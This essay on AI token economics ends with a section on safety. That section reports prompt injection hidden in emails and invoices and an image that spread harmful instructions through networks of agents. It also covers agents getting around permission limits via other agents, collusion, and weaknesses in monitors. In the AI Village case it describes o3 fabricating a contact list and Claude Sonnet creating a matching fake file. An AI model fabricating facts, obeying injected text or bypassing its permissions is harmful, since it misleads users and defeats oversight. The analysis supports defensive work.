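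Ramp's weekly pattern and OpenRouter's agent-like keys are compatible if most agents run during office hours for someone who is waiting for the result, such as an engineer who starts an agent on Tuesday afternoon and checks its work an hour later. The weekly pattern is evidence against agents that run without people, but it doesn't show that agents are rare.

European firms report little full automation either. In the European Commission's poll, only 2 per cent said they fully automate decisions, and most users described their use as limited and experimental.

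### A few firms buy most of the tokens

A token total mostly reflects a small group of companies because spending is so concentrated. On Ramp, 1 per cent of businesses bring in 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian finds that these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and that AI spending is failing to spread beyond those sectors.

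The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, less than the $20 price of the cheapest subscription. A typical firm in the top 1 per cent spends 625 times as much per employee. Suppose that 100 firms spend $100 between them and one of them accounts for $80. The total would rise by 20 per cent if the other 99 all doubled their spending, or if the largest spent 25 per cent more. AI use could therefore spread to many firms while barely changing the totals, and a pause among a few hundred start-ups can look like the end of the boom.

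Anthropic's prospectus shows a similar divide among its customers. Rijo reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while people on the Enterprise plan who don't write code spend an average of under $75 a month. Anthropic also says that adoption of Cowork, its agent for office work released in January 2026, has outpaced that of Claude Code, its coding agent, at the same stage. If the people adopting Cowork are also the ones spending under $75, office workers are taking up agents quickly but using few tokens.

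The most common uses of AI do not consume the most tokens. Engineering dominates spending on Ramp, where customer service and support accounted for less than 1 per cent of it as recently as June. But among European firms that use AI or algorithmic management, 47 per cent use it for customer service, more than for any other purpose.

#### Size, industry and country

Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of the Census data up to early October, 40.7 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, up from about 30 per cent in February. The figure was 23.8 per cent for those with 20 to 49 employees and 21.1 per cent for those with 5 to 9. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind in every European country studied.

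Large companies don't necessarily use AI heavily, though. SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip industry, puts AI spending at the median Fortune 500 company below $100 per employee per year. Many of the more technically advanced ones spend under $2,000, mostly in engineering and data science. These companies already count as users in any adoption survey, so if agents spread through their other departments, F would stay the same and U would rise.

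Industry matters more than size for AI adoption in Ramp's data, according to the FRED Blog. Information companies, which include software and publishing, have led since 2023, followed closely by finance. Construction, hotels and restaurants come last. In Finland, 96 per cent of firms in publishing and IT services used AI in spring 2026.

AI adoption also varies widely between countries. In 2025, 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat's survey, compared with 38 per cent in Finland. Finland's share then rose 17 points in a single year. Firms in Finland pay roughly the same token prices as firms elsewhere, so price can't explain the gap, although falling prices may have helped adoption grow everywhere.

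#### What moved to cheap models

Ramp attributes most of the recent growth in volume on its platform to cheap standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Frontier models still accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

Customer support is the most likely example of a use that cheap models made practical. Its share of spending on Ramp jumped between June and October, as the prices of small models fell sharply. Kharazian suspects the money went to chatbots that answer customers. The timing fits the Jevons argument, though the buyers may have planned the spending before prices fell.

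Engineering has mostly stayed with the expensive models. Its token use is rising while its spending is below the summer peak, which looks more like existing work getting cheaper than like new work. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, writes that models designed to do one kind of business task with few tokens also threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth. Such models could bring in new firms while reducing token use.

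Open-weight models have not spread far among ordinary businesses. Among firms on Ramp, 6.4 per cent of those that pay for AI use them, or 3.6 per cent of the total. Both figures are too high, because Ramp counts every firm that pays a routing platform, and those platforms also sell closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that some firms choose Chinese models for specific tasks, but that this had not visibly reduced the number paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models have won a much larger share on OpenRouter, probably because heavy users have moved existing work to them.

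### Budgets, caps and what companies cut first

The firms that bought the most tokens were also the ones that hit their budget limits. Like Uber, ServiceNow used up its 2026 AI budget early, according to Ramp, which also cites reports that Microsoft had begun to cancel direct licences for Claude Code. For the biggest spenders, AI costs rise by at least 50 per cent in about one month out of four, which makes an annual budget difficult to keep.

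The most repeated story seems unlikely. An unnamed consultant told Axios that one company spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to limit its employees' licences. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $50 billion a year at the time, so this one customer would have accidentally provided about 12 per cent of a month's revenue.

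The evidence that companies were disappointed is better. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 per cent. Even Sam Altman called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

Companies seem to have cut the price they pay per token before they cut access. Businesses told Ramp they had set company-wide defaults that steer staff away from frontier models, because standard models perform well and cost less. Some also stopped rewarding use for its own sake. Duolingo, for example, backed away from judging employees partly on how much they used AI. Such incentives can raise L without any new use, so part of the growth in tokens early in the year may have been waste.

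The number of paying firms kept growing. In August, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI both rose slightly, even as spending per employee fell among the top 1 per cent.

A cap on each employee's AI spending can cut a firm's bill sharply without affecting most users. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, of whom two run agents all day at $5,000 a month each and the other 98 spend $20 each. A monthly cap of $1,000 per person would lower the bill from $11,960 to $3,960. Spending would fall by two-thirds while the number of users stayed the same. If many firms did this, the drop would look like falling demand for AI in total spending figures.

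Caps may also slow diffusion in ways that would not show up in the data. The two heavy users might have been building something the whole firm would later have used. A finance department that has just overspent may turn down the next team that asks for an agent. Cheaper tokens loosen both limits, because the same $1,000 pays for more work.

### Measurements that would separate new use from deeper use

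Token sellers already have most of the data needed to measure how widely agents are spreading. A company such as OpenAI or OpenRouter could follow a fixed group of customers and report how many of them ran an agent each week, in how many departments or workflows, and how many tokens each workflow used. If the number of firms running agents rose 1.3-fold, workflows per firm 1.5-fold, and tokens per workflow fourfold, total tokens would rise 7.8-fold, but the spread of agents to more firms and workflows would account for only a 1.95-fold increase.

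Sellers should report the median firm's token use as well as the total, which depends mainly on the largest buyers. Counting cached input separately from new input and output would also help. In the table above, going from 20 to 40 calls multiplies total tokens by 3.3 but new input and output by only about 1.8.

Measuring how independent the agents are would require a record of who or what started each run and who acted on the result, as Kharazian's reader suggested. A program that starts runs on a schedule and passes the output straight to a customer involves more independent agents than an engineer who reads every line, even if both use the same number of tokens on the same weekday.

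Statistical agencies could cover the firms that any one seller's data would miss. The Census Bureau asks about AI in general, so a firm that uses a chatbot to polish emails gives the same answer as one that uses agents to do its accounts. One extra question would separate them: "In the last two weeks, did AI complete any task of several steps without a person approving each step?" If the Bureau also asked which business functions used AI this way, and kept the wording unchanged through the next round of price cuts, it could track F and U for agents directly.

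## Effects on output, jobs and electricity

If agents spread to many more firms and workflows, they will take over tasks that people do now. Many writers apply the Jevons paradox here too, arguing that when AI makes a kind of work cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that the number of workers rises. In this version, human labour corresponds to coal, AI to the better furnace, and the workers' product, such as software, to iron.

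The claims about workers and tokens depend on different elasticities, so either can be true without the other. If token prices fall, firms might buy few extra tokens and still hire more programmers, or buy many more tokens and hire fewer programmers.

### When cheaper work creates jobs

Suppose each worker in an industry comes to produce a times as much as before, and the price of the product falls to match, to 1/a of its old level. If h is the price elasticity of demand for the product, customers buy aʰ times as much. Dividing output by output per worker gives the new level of employment as a multiple of the old one:

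employment = aʰ ÷ a = aʰ⁻¹

If output per worker doubles and h is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and employment rises by 41 per cent. If h is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and employment falls by 29 per cent.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same threshold, with jobs growing only if h is above 1. The derivation assumes that competition passes the whole saving on to customers, that wages and incomes stay the same, and that labour is the only cost. If output per worker doubled and firms kept the saving as profit instead of lowering the price, employment would halve whatever the value of h. If wages are half the cost of a product and the other half does not change, the same doubling lowers the price by only a quarter.

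| Elasticity of demand for the product (h) | Jobs after output per worker doubles, if wages are the whole cost | Jobs if wages are half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% fewer | 42% fewer |
| 1 | no change | 33% fewer |
| 1.5 | 41% more | 23% fewer |
| 2.5 | 183% more | 3% more |

When wages are half the cost, employment rises only if h is above about 2.4. People who say that cheaper work creates jobs usually have the middle column in mind.

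The formula also assumes that every unit of output still needs some human work. Bessen argues that machines have rarely replaced workers completely, but an agent that settled insurance claims without supervision could handle a hundred times as many with no extra staff. Where some human work remains, total hours can still rise. In the earlier bookkeeping example, the firm ran 25 times as many tasks, so the bookkeeper's total hours would rise by about half even though only one accepted result in ten needed checking. That example assumed an elasticity of 1.5. At 0.5, the same agents would cut the hours by more than 80 per cent.

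The two Jevons claims can also conflict. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, model customers who divide a fixed budget between human-made and AI-made services. (This is Rajesh Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan of earlier sections.) Suppose the AI service falls from half the price of the human one to a tenth. If customers readily swap one for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, AI's share of spending rises from 67 to 91 per cent and spending on human work falls. If the two work better together, with an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share falls from 41 to 24 per cent and spending on human work rises.

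Because the budget in this model is fixed, cheaper AI can earn its sellers more money only if less is spent on human workers. Narayanan and Pace accept that AI could enlarge the whole market, as the optimistic case for jobs requires.

### Textiles, steel and cars

Bessen's evidence comes from American industries that went through both phases. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If imports supplied a constant share of that cloth, making it took more than three times as much labour as before. Employment in broadwoven cloth later fell from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and employment in primary steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign trade caused some of the losses, particularly after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of them to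 technology and changing demand.

The explanation resembles the threshold argument about tasks for agents. People value a first set of clothes highly and curtains much less. When cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many new uses affordable, and h is above 1. Once most people have all the cloth they want, a further cut adds little demand. Bessen shows that several common distributions of value across uses produce this pattern. It also fits the history of lighting, where the elasticity fell below 1 around 1900.

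Rising incomes could have caused some of the early growth, but in *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) thinks price mattered more, because demand took off after particular inventions: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. He concludes that today's technologies may shrink some industries while others grow, and that workers may face disruptive moves between them.

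Three industries that grew very large can't show how often cheaper production leads to a boom in jobs. Output per worker also grew slowly in cotton textiles, by about 3 per cent a year, so it took more than two decades to double. If AI doubled output per worker in five years in an industry with an h of 0.5, employment would fall by 29 per cent, too fast for retirements to absorb most of the loss.

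### Software developers

Software should be the best case for the optimistic argument, because people keep finding new uses for it. The Boston University institute that Bessen directs says in its report on developers that higher productivity has brought lower prices, new products and more developers (TPRI, 2026). Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that the number of coders is still growing, but much more slowly since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Coders make up about 3.7 per cent of American workers, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched*.

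Crane and Soto show that the slowdown in coders' employment was not caused by slower growth in the industries that employ them, so they suggest that something affected the occupation directly. AI is an obvious candidate, but the timing alone can't separate its effect from that of the end of the pandemic hiring boom at technology companies. Slower employment growth could also mean that demand is elastic, but not elastic enough to keep up the earlier pace.

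*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It compares firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using data on about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more changes for review. But the number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, possibly by chance, and the study rules out a rise of more than 12 per cent.

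Reviewers had become the bottleneck, taking longer, writing more comments and sending a larger share of the code back for revision. The study finds no significant effect on employment either. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in firms' total staff and of more than 13.8 per cent in engineers, so a moderate loss of engineering jobs remains possible. If software output barely rose, the study has not yet tested whether demand for software is elastic.

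Companies that blame layoffs on AI may be overstating its effect on jobs. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines several layoffs that companies or the press blamed on AI. Block, the maker of Cash App, cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York requires companies that announce mass layoffs to say whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers.

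The form relies on companies' honesty, and some have reasons not to tick the box. But a survey of more than 1,000 executives, also cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, supports the same conclusion. It found that 21 per cent had made large job cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and 2 per cent because of AI they were already using.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it to users. They expect AI to shrink the writing, and the other two parts to stay hard to automate even as models improve. The code review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton describe supports this view for agents up to early 2026. It would be weaker evidence if agents learned to review code well, which is easier than learning to review most other kinds of work.

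### Radiologists and customer service

Radiology is often cited as an example of a failed forecast. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was growing. The Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) points to rising use of scans and heavier workloads. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, though technicians operate the scanners rather than interpret the images.

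None of this shows that AI created the demand, since an ageing population needs more scans anyway. Bessen's mechanism also depends on a fall in price, and a hospital that reads scans faster does not necessarily charge patients less. High pay and heavy workloads suggest that radiologists are in short supply and that AI has not replaced them, which is better evidence for slow institutional adaptation than for the Jevons argument.

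Customer service looks more vulnerable. Cheaper support does not give customers many more missing parcels to report, so h is probably below 1 for routine enquiries. Some firms that never offered support at night might start to, but AI agents could do most of that new work. Businesses on Ramp were already moving money quickly into AI for support in autumn 2026. However, firms that replace staff with AI risk having to rehire, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the payments company Klarna, which reversed course on AI, as an example.

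### Young workers

The strongest sign that AI may be reducing jobs comes from workers at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to study occupations exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software engineering and customer service. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

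The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June and puts the gap at 19 per cent. It finds no widespread job losses. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people and is largest where AI does the task instead of helping a person do it. Where AI mostly helps, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This matches the condition in Bessen's formula that technology must make workers more productive without replacing them.

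Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that AI is reducing young people's employment. In government records, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent by the end of 2025, relative to other industries and to older workers. The same calculation gives falls of 15 and 18 per cent for the years after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, before chatbots could write code. Young workers' relative employment in these industries seems to fall whenever firms become cautious about hiring.

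In those recessions, however, exposed industries cut workers of all ages, whereas this time their employment of older workers held up. The recent gap is also wider than in most periods without a recession. Something unusual probably happened, and AI and higher interest rates are both possible causes. In a second government source, the gap is 12 per cent or only 2 per cent, depending on how Meng and Chen combine the occupations.

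Other studies also disagree. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, a 2026 review, reports research by Iscenko and Millet in which job advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell in parallel from a peak in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Meng and Chen cite one study in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and another in which Danish employers did not.

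*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Unemployment figures can miss the change that *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* describes, because a graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed.

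Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, while SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* says AI may partly explain a hard job market for new graduates. Most of these data end before or during the summer of 2026, so they can't yet show much about how employers responded to the price war. None of the studies measures the effect of token prices.

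### Why many more agents may add little output

The number of agents can grow a lot without a large rise in output. In the earlier example, a firm has ten times as many tasks at each lower level of value. When the cost of a task falls from $100 to 10 cents, the firm's agents do over a thousand times as many tasks, but the total value of their results rises only from $1,000 to $4,000.

Bottlenecks further limit the gains in output. Suppose engineers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, 20 per cent reviewing it and the rest on other work. If agents let them write 30 per cent more code per hour, the time needed to finish a feature falls by 9 per cent and output rises by about 10 per cent. If reviews also take a fifth longer, output rises by less than 6 per cent. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only two-thirds unless the other steps also sped up.

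By the same arithmetic, if agents halved the cost of tasks that make up 5 per cent of an economy's costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2.5 per cent. That would be a large gain from one technology, though much smaller than one might expect from the growth in token use.

Gross domestic product (GDP) also leaves out most token sales, since it counts only final goods and services. Tokens that a bank buys to review contracts are a cost of banking. They raise GDP only if the bank serves its customers better or frees staff for other useful work. Highfill and Samuels note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the American accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists must estimate its effect indirectly.

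### Data centres, the stock market and productivity

So far, AI has affected GDP mainly through spending on data centres and the rise in share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated both effects with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of this extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American GDP.

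| Furman's simulation | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% higher | 0.1 points lower |
| Data centres and the stock market boom, so far | 0.6% higher | 0.3 points lower |
| Data centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | 0.45% higher | 0.25 points lower |
| Data centre spending keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | 0.7% higher | 0.35 points lower |

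The first estimate is close to simple arithmetic, since a quarter of 1.3 per cent is about 0.3 per cent. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds a similar offset in the official figures for the third quarter, when AI investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

Furman's figures measure demand, so data centres would add the same amount to GDP during construction even if no agent ever ran in them. The simulations also leave out productivity gains, and Furman describes the signs of these as "debatable and not large". If data centre spending and AI share prices both fell back, growth would drop by about half a percentage point the following year and a quarter point the year after.

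Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and is limited in how it handles the financial system, so a crash could do more damage than it estimates. The boom may also displace other spending. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP, and Furman thinks this is partly because higher interest rates discourage building elsewhere.

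The spread of agents should eventually show up in productivity figures. American productivity growth doubled in 2025, and Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the argument that the economy has entered a "harvest phase". On this argument, measured productivity follows a J-curve. It dips at first because firms spend time and money on training staff and reorganising work, which the statistics do not count as output. It rises later, as it did after factories reorganised around electric motors.

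In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) instead think the 2025 improvement mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI spread. They think AI's effect is small so far but expect large gains in time. A July note from the Federal Reserve also finds only limited signs of broad change in output and employment data, although financial markets have reacted strongly.

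Industry data give more favourable but less stable results. Highfill and Samuels' main estimate links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs. It also links AI to a shift towards younger, less educated workers, the opposite of what the payroll data suggest. These results weaken when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread. The dispute is hard to settle because people who expect AI to raise productivity can explain low productivity now as the early part of a J-curve, when firms are preparing for later gains. They would have a stronger case if productivity grew faster over the next few years in the industries that took up AI first, such as software and finance, than in the others.

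### Electricity and the literal Jevons question

Jevons's argument applies almost directly to electricity. Better chips and software reduce the power needed for each token, which could lead data centres to use more power in total.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that generating one output token takes between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours, depending on the size of the model, and uses 0.0005 as a middle value. At that value, the 10,000 output tokens written by the 20-call agent described earlier would take 5 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for half an hour. If a billion people each ran ten such agents a day, the output alone would use about 18 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, equivalent to 0.4 per cent of American electricity generation. Processing the agents' much longer input would add to this.

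Those figures are probably too low. Litowitz and colleagues, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), say that AI used 53 to 76 TWh of electricity in the United States in 2024. They also estimate that the world was using about a trillion tokens a day. At their middle value for energy per token, this would take less than 0.2 TWh a year, about 0.3 per cent of what AI used in the United States alone. They attribute the gap to spare capacity for which companies had not yet deployed hardware. But the IEA figure is for electricity that AI actually consumed, so something else must have used it. Training, other kinds of AI, input tokens and idle machines could each explain part of the gap, and the estimates of token use or energy per token may be very inaccurate.

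#### Tokens against efficiency

Litowitz and colleagues cite IEA projections that American AI will use 165 to 326 TWh of electricity in 2028, which implies growth of roughly 26 to 50 per cent a year from 2024. Even the top of that range would be about 7 per cent of American generation. Token use has grown much faster than the projected growth in electricity use. If it only tripled each year from 2024 to 2028, it would grow 81-fold, and energy per token would have to fall 16-fold to 32-fold for the projections to hold.

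Such a fall is possible. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, before counting better chips. But Google's token count grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. If energy per token had fallen threefold, the electricity used to process them would still have more than doubled. Much of the growth may have been cached text, which takes little computing, but any customers who moved to larger models would have pushed energy use up.

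Litowitz and colleagues take the growth as proof of the Jevons paradox. They say the market grows more than tenfold with each tenfold fall in cost, which amounts to an elasticity above 1. They offer DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025 as an example but give no measurements of the response to it. They also note that some of the fall in price came from competition, which saves no energy.

The estimated elasticity of token use from OpenRouter is 0.87 for the full response to a change in list price. At that elasticity, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise token use 7.4-fold and cut electricity use by about a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, electricity use would triple. Data centres could use far more power in either case, because better models and new customers also raise demand.

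The size of the rebound also depends on what an improvement saves. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million output tokens costs about 3.5 cents on the middle estimate, or 3 per cent of Luna's price of $1.20. An improvement that only halved electricity use would cut that price by about 1.5 per cent, so customers would buy only slightly more tokens and nearly all the energy savings would remain. Most improvements also let each chip produce more tokens, which saves far more money and brings a much larger rebound. Because electricity is such a small share of the price, higher electricity prices would do little to slow the spread of agents. Tripling them would add 7 cents to the cost of a million tokens.

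#### When chips and power run short

When chips or grid connections are scarce, more efficient software leaves AI's electricity use about the same, because waiting customers take up the computing it frees. If companies can't get more chips, the number they already have limits how much electricity AI can use. By May 2026 the rising cost of memory chips was already reaching buyers of consumer electronics, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog.

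When an improvement saves only power, the saving lasts if chips are scarce, and the site's power bill falls. But if the site has used up its grid connection and more chips are available, the owner can install them until the site uses the full connection again. The energy saving can then disappear completely, even if its effect on price would barely have changed demand.

In the longer run, electricity use depends on whether the extra tokens raise revenue. Suppose a data centre on a 100-megawatt connection doubles its output of tokens with more efficient chips. If the token price falls by 30 per cent (a demand elasticity of about 1.9), revenue rises by 40 per cent and the owner has a reason to build a second site, so electricity use eventually rises. If the price falls by 60 per cent (an elasticity of about 0.8), revenue drops by a fifth and a second site is harder to justify. A shortage of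 chips or grid capacity can postpone the rise in electricity use that Jevons would predict, but once new chips and power lines arrive, electricity use again depends on demand for tokens.

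## Effects on safety and security

An agent that almost never makes a serious mistake can still do a lot of harm if firms run enough copies of it. Safety therefore depends on how many tasks agents do and how capable each agent is. Cheap tokens also affect security, because criminals can use the same models as firms.

### More tasks, more errors

The expected number of serious errors, such as deleting a customer's records or paying a forged invoice, is the number of tasks times the error rate. The table uses an assumed rate of one serious error per 100,000 tasks.

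| Tasks per day | Serious errors per day | Error rate that would keep the total at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

If use grows a hundredfold, the error rate has to fall to a hundredth of its old level to keep the number of errors the same. Reliability shows little sign of improving that fast. On OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra closed only a fifth of the gap between its predecessor's score and a perfect one, while Google's token count grew 6.7-fold in a year. The comparison is loose, since most benchmark failures would not be serious errors and some of the growth in tokens came from longer runs. But longer runs also give an agent more chances to make a mistake.

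Growth can also turn very rare failures into regular events. A developer would probably never see a once-in-a-billion-tasks failure in testing, but it would occur about once every three years at a million tasks a day and every ten days at a hundred million.

An agent that replaces an equally error-prone clerk adds no errors. According to the Jevons argument, however, much of the growth will come from work that nobody did before, and every error in that work adds to the total. The stakes are often low, because a task worth doing only at 10 cents is not usually critical. But the damage also depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that sorts emails for a fraction of a cent can do serious harm if it can also delete accounts.

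Errors may also come in bursts. A model might make no serious errors for 99 days and then 1,000 on the hundredth, when a popular supplier changes the layout of its invoices. That averages ten a day, but staff who can correct ten errors a day could not cope with 1,000 at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns of such correlated failures, since few companies can afford to train the best models and many agents will therefore probably run on similar ones.

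### How much work people can check

Cheaper tokens do not make human review cheaper. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and needs two minutes to check a task. Each check costs $1, while the 20-call agent from the first section does the task for about 8 cents, so the check costs about 12 times as much as the work. If tokens become 90 per cent cheaper, the check costs about 125 times as much, and a firm that wants to save more money has little left to cut except the review.

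At a million tasks a day, about 5,000 such reviewers could check every task and would see all ten serious errors. At a hundred million tasks a day, they could check only 1 per cent. If they chose tasks at random, they would see about ten serious errors and miss the other 990. Checking every task would take 476,000 reviewers.

Firms can instead reserve people's time for the most dangerous actions. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning from December, recommends that any internal AI tool that reads emails, invoices or other outside material should need a person's approval to make payments, change records or alter system settings, because an attacker can hide instructions in that material. If one task in a hundred involves such an action, the same 5,000 reviewers could check all of those actions even at a hundred million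 tasks a day. However, the firm has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a dangerous one.

Another option is to have a second model read everything and pass suspicious cases to people. Suppose this monitor catches 99 per cent of serious errors and wrongly flags one sound task in 1,000. At a hundred million tasks a day, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 errors and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Around 480 reviewers could handle the alerts, a thousandth of the number needed to check everything. But only about one alert in a hundred would be real, and reviewers who see so many false alarms may well miss the real errors.

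Better monitors would help, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### When agents act on one another

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, although firms increasingly run them in groups. Agents from different companies will also interact more often as customers and suppliers adopt them. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way (miscoordination), agents with different goals may harm each other (conflict), and agents that should compete may cooperate, for example by keeping prices high (collusion). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, concludes that tests of single agents cannot predict these group effects.

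Mistakes can also build up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current one would lose less each time. But a model that kept 99.5 per cent of the facts at each step would still lose about 40 per cent of them over 100 steps.

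Attacks can also spread between agents. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image, introduced into a network of up to a million agents, spread harmful instructions through the agents' ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would reach a million.

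*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a failure that happened without an attacker. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

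Having agents check each other works less well when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the extra tokens don't reduce errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. The monitor in the previous example would have the same weakness. If it shared the agents' blind spots on half of the errors, at least 500 a day would get through instead of ten.

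Agents can also get around limits on their permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds may ask one that is, and the second may treat the request as legitimate. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, and it affects ordinary software too. A test of either agent alone might find nothing wrong. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs for 10 agents to 4,950 for 100, although most pairs will never interact.

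Experts disagree about how much groups of agents add to the risks of single agents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent fears losing track of "the millions of autonomous AI agents running around", while another thinks groups of agents mainly make other risks worse, rather than being a risk of their own. So far, the evidence comes mainly from experiments, many with old models. A firm that runs every agent in a system can log what they do, restrict what they pass to each other and shut them all down. Reid and colleagues point out that the firm has less of this control when its agents deal with those of other organisations, and least on the open internet.

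### Cyberattacks by agents

Misuse offers the clearest real-world evidence that cheap agents can do harm at scale. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The attackers use software frameworks that security testers built for authorised tests. The NCSC said that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, largely because these frameworks are widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

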